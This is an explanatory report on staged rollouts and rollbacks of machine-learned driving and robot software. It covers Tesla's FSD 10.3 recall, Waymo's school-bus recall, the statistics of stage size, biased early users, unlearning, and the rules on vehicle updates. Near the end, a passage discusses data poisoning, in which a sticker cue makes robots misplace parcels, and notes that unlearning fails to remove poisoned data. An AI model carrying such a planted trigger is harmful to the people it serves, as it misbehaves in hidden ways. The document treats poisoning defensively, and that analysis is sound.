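Version 15 reached its first customers on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that earlier that day Musk had announced a wide release for December. A stage is useful only if bad results can delay the next one, and an announced date puts pressure on the people who would have to order the delay. Tesla has missed such dates before, so the announcement doesn't prove that the company would ignore a bad result.

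### FSD Beta 10.3

The best-documented withdrawal of a Tesla release took place over one weekend in October 2021. Teixeira and Jin reported Musk's public posts about it for Reuters, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) contains Tesla's own chronology.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 22 October | Tesla misses the planned release date |
| Saturday 23 October | Musk says internal testers have found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, and that a fix is in progress |
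| Late Saturday | Tesla releases 10.3 to its early-access drivers |
| Sunday morning | Drivers report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking |
| Within hours | Tesla cancels installations that haven't started, and turns off the warnings and emergency braking or restores earlier software on affected cars |
| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduce the fault, find the cause and build a corrected version |
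| Sunday night | Staff test the corrected version |
| Monday morning | Tesla starts to release it and turns the safety features back on |
| Tuesday 26 October | Tesla decides to issue a recall |

The recall report attributes the fault to broken communication between two chips, not to retraining. The new software caused this when a car woke from Sentry Mode or a similar standby mode, in which one chip sleeps to save power. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have. They could output a negative speed for another vehicle, and the car responded with a warning or by braking.

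The final report counts 11,728 cars. The first version that NHTSA received, on 29 October, gave 11,704, the number used in press reports such as Claims Journal (2021). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* describes a reported near miss in which a Tesla braked and tried to steer around an object that wasn't there, almost hitting another car. The Tesla's driver said Autopilot was off at the time.

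Tesla's internal tests caught the left-turn regression but missed a fault that depended on how the car had been parked. Musk argued correctly that no internal team could test every hardware configuration in all conditions, but that didn't require Tesla to expose nearly 12,000 cars in one night.

A smaller first stage might have caught the fault if it had included enough cars. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one report would have been only 28% with a first stage of 100 cars, but 96% with 1,000. Automatic records of emergency braking would probably have revealed the problem sooner, since many drivers never report a false warning.

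### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns all the driverless taxis that its recall affected, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) identifies the software release of 20 August 2025 as the source of the fault. Cars with this software sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

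The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. An older feature was supposed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature then made the car move. The filing doesn't say whether the change involved retraining a network. Either way, the example shows how a new component can cause a regression through an old, unchanged one.

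Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, almost four weeks after the release date. The first known event occurred on 22 September, about a week later. The limited deployment may have included too few encounters with stopped school buses to reveal the problem, since these encounters happen only at certain times on school days. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of illegal passes and found the cause.

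On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It released the fix in stages too, between 5 and 17 November. Staging a fix reduces the risk of new problems, but it leaves the known fault on the remaining cars for longer. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

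The fix didn't end the incidents in Austin, Texas. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the school district as saying that five of its 19 recorded violations came after a letter from Waymo on 5 November about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, when every car had it. The agency hasn't determined their cause, which may differ from that of the earlier incidents.

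In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars might enter a motorway construction zone at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Testers who check each behaviour separately can miss faults like these, and a small first stage of a rollout may not include the combination of conditions that causes them.

### How long a stage has to last

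Suppose a car fleet has one serious event per million miles, and a new version doubles the rate to two. Over 9 million miles, the old version would have 9 events on average and the new one 18. If the operator stops the release at 15 or more events, it has about an 80% chance of catching the faulty version. A version with the same rate as the old one would also be stopped about 4% of the time.

At 30 miles a day each, 10,000 cars take 30 days to drive 9 million miles. A larger first stage would finish sooner, and it would need the same number of miles and cause the same harm over them, 9 extra serious events on average. But the operator also needs time to collect the reports, investigate them and withdraw the version. The cars keep driving during that delay, so a larger stage causes proportionally more harm in that time.

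The table is based on an assumed three-day delay. The last row uses a fleet size of 1.7 million, the number of paying Full Self-Driving customers reported in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

| Cars with the new version | Time to drive 9 million miles | Extra serious events during a three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 days | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 0.9 |
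| 1.7 million | 4 hours | 153 |

Detecting a change in the rate of rarer events takes more driving. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) cites Tesla's claim of one major collision for every 6 million miles with the system engaged. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 54 million miles. To cover that distance in a month, version 15's first wave would need around 60,000 cars, each driving 30 miles a day with the system on.

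Operators therefore also monitor more frequent events, such as human takeovers. The Standard's *Tesla shares surge as Musk promises wide FSD v15 rollout next month* mentions crowdsourced data in which version 14 needed a critical takeover every 1,000 to 1,400 miles. At one takeover every 1,200 miles, the same test needs only 10,800 miles to detect a doubling of the rate, which 360 cars would cover in a day. Takeover rates reflect only faults that drivers notice and correct. If a model gets slightly worse at detecting cyclists, takeovers may not increase before a car hits a cyclist.

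Takeover records also have to be accurate. With version 14, Tesla asked drivers to choose a reason each time they took over, and the menu stayed on the screen until they did. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many annoyed owners simply pressed "Critical". Version 15 no longer has the menu.

Suppose 10 out of 100 takeovers are critical, and drivers also wrongly press "Critical" for a third of the other 90. The recorded count is then 40. If a bad release causes 10 more critical takeovers, the count rises to 50, an increase of only a quarter even though the number of critical takeovers has doubled.

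### First users who differ from the rest

People who volunteer for new software often drive in different places from other customers, which can make a worse model look better. Suppose the old version has 0.5 serious events per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns. The new version has the same rate on motorways but 4 in towns.

The first users do 90% of their driving on motorways, so their rate with the new version is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85. The other drivers split their driving equally between motorways and towns, and their rate with the old version is 1.25. Comparing the two rates makes the new version look about a third safer, but when the other drivers receive it, their rate rises to 2.25.

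Comparing the first users with their own earlier record is better, but still understates the problem. Their rate rose from 0.65 to 0.85, an increase of 31%, while the rest of the fleet would see an increase of 80%. The operator can avoid this by giving the new version to randomly chosen cars and comparing them with other randomly chosen cars that keep the old one. It should also compare results for motorways and towns separately. A warehouse operator could put the new model on one robot at each of many sites, instead of on all the robots at its friendliest customer.

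Influencers may be especially poor first users for this purpose. If Tesla prioritized data from drivers who post videos, as its former workers told Business Insider, a first stage made up of those drivers tests the model on some of the roads best represented in its training data. The first cars to receive an update can also have hardware that is unrepresentative of the fleet. In the first days of version 15, the public trackers had recorded it only on Model Y cars with Tesla's newer computer.

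Volunteer data can also mislead outsiders about how widely a release has spread. BASENOR's *FSD 14.3 Hits 42% on Tracker Database* (2026) reports that 42% of the cars in one volunteer database were running 14.3 in early May. A few days earlier, 14.3.2, an update to 14.3, had reached less than 1% of North American Teslas.

Even so, employees and enthusiasts are a good group to start with because they expect faults, watch the car closely and are more likely to report what went wrong. It would be sensible to use them to find obvious problems first, and then use a random sample to measure whether the new version is safer, though other road users have no say at either stage.

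### What staging would cost the fast research fleets

The research fleets of 2026 send new weights to all their robots within minutes, without sending them to a smaller group first. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the downside of adding that step.

In one eight-hour run, the 16 robots that Wang and colleagues used completed 1,604 episodes, or about 12.5 an hour each. Suppose two robots had to make 30 attempts in total with each new version before the other 14 received it. Each trial would take 72 minutes, so a four-hour session would allow three releases. Thirty attempts would easily reveal a drop from 95% success to 50%, but detecting a drop to 90% would take the two robots 17 hours.

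The robots that wait would still collect data, but with an older policy, so their data would include mistakes that the learner may already have corrected. In *SOP*, the grocery model took 2.4 times as long to reach 80% success with one robot as with four. If only the robots with the newest weights produced useful data, testing each version on one robot in four would slow learning by the same factor. The real slowdown should be smaller, because data from a slightly older policy is still useful. In the phone-packing experiment by Yu and colleagues, updating less often even helped, up to a point.

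Software could instead monitor a fast fleet's results and roll back automatically when they get worse. Wang and colleagues' robots finish about 50 episodes every 15 minutes. At a 95% success rate, two or three of those should fail. If 15 fail, the software could restore a version from before the decline began. This doesn't slow learning while things go well, but a bad version would run on every robot for 15 minutes or more.

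That may be acceptable for robots that handle groceries in a laboratory with staff beside them, but it would be reckless for machines that could injure someone in those 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their learning method doesn't explicitly take safe execution into account.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the old weights but leaves the recordings that caused the fault in the experience buffer. In an earlier example, one robot with a faulty camera or arm pulled the whole fleet's reach towards an error of 3.2 mm. Suppose each round of training moves the model's error halfway to that value. After the first round the error is 1.6 mm, and the operator restores the old version, which has no error. If the data stays the same, the next round produces the 1.6 mm error again.

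The bad version also leaves its recordings in the buffer. Some are useful, such as correctly labelled failures, but others may be failures that an automatic check marked as successes.

Other models can also inherit a fault. Elluswamy said v14 Lite "distills the driving behavior" of the version for newer cars, meaning the smaller network learns from the larger one. If the larger network had a fault, the smaller one might learn it and keep it even after Tesla withdrew the larger one. According to version 15's release notes, Tesla's cars, its robotaxis and the Optimus humanoid share a vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, so a problem in that encoder could require a rollback on each of the three.

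A faulty update can also affect records outside the training data. During the 10.3 weekend, false collision warnings lowered some drivers' safety scores, which Tesla uses to set insurance prices. The Drive reported that the corrected software didn't appear to have restored those scores.

Rolling back has its own drawbacks. The old version lacks the new one's fixes, and some drivers who returned to older software after 10.3 lost the beta completely. While Tesla prepared its correction, some cars drove without automatic emergency braking. Four days after Tesla began releasing the corrected version, 17 cars still didn't have it.

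### Removing the bad data

To repair a model properly, engineers first stop training and use data lineage to trace all data from the faulty source, such as a camera that had been loose since March. They remove those episodes and their labels from the training pool, then restore a snapshot of the weights from before the first bad episode entered the pool. That snapshot may be much older than the last version customers liked, because a small error can build up for months before anyone complains.

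They then retrain from that snapshot on the cleaned pool. Good recordings from after March can stay, so the fleet doesn't lose everything it has learned since. The new model still has to go through the usual tests and another staged rollout.

Wang and colleagues' system already has part of what this requires. It gives each snapshot of the training data a version number, so that all the computers in the learner use the same data at the same step. A company that kept those snapshots could work out which episodes were available to a particular model.

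Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of certain recordings from a model without retraining it from scratch. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' answers. Deleting a recording then requires retraining only the model that used it. A fleet could keep each site's data in its own part, so a bad site would affect only one model. But no model would learn from more than one site, which would lose much of the benefit of a shared pool.

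Other methods adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the recordings it should forget. These methods take less computation but are less reliable. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers and language models. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2021 that nobody can confirm from the weights alone that a model has forgotten something, because different training sets can lead to the same weights.

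Even full retraining doesn't work if engineers miss some of the bad data. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2024 that most methods, including retraining from scratch, needed to know about most of the manipulated data to correct a model. In the earlier sticker example, robots trained on 100 poisoned recordings and 5 correct ones put stickered parcels about 19 mm out of place. If engineers find and delete 90 of the poisoned recordings, the remaining 10 still outnumber the correct ones, and the error falls only to 10/15 × 20 ≈ 13 mm.

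Removing everything from the suspect source would be safer, even though this loses some good data. Engineers can also add correct examples. With 95 new recordings of robots handling stickered parcels properly, the 10 bad ones that nobody found would cause an error of only 1.8 mm. But to add the right examples, engineers have to know that the sticker is the cue, and discovering that is often the hardest part.

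### What the rules require

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing updates before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. It must record the software versions in its approved systems, assess whether an update affects safety or the approval, and inform owners. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but drives badly.

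ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, explains how to organise this work, from preparing an update to delivering it to vehicles. It is voluntary, but carmakers can use it to help show that they meet the UN rule.

The United States doesn't require approval before an update. A manufacturer has to file a report with NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA said that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any over-the-air update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk". The notice can come after the repair. Waymo, for example, finished updating its cars on 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. The main benefit to outsiders was the filing, which identified the release and explained the fault.

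China imposes more controls before an update is released. Carmakers must file their updates with the industry ministry, and since 2021 they have needed approval for updates that add or change automated driving functions. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the ministry had also told carmakers not to test and improve driver assistance through updates to customers' cars without approval. An early-access programme like Tesla's would probably need approval under that policy.

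These rules are for road vehicles, so they don't cover a robot arm in a warehouse. From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to require some machines to record the safety software installed after they were sold. A model that only chooses where to grip a parcel may not count as safety software. None of these rules specifically requires an operator to remove bad recordings from its training data after a rollback.
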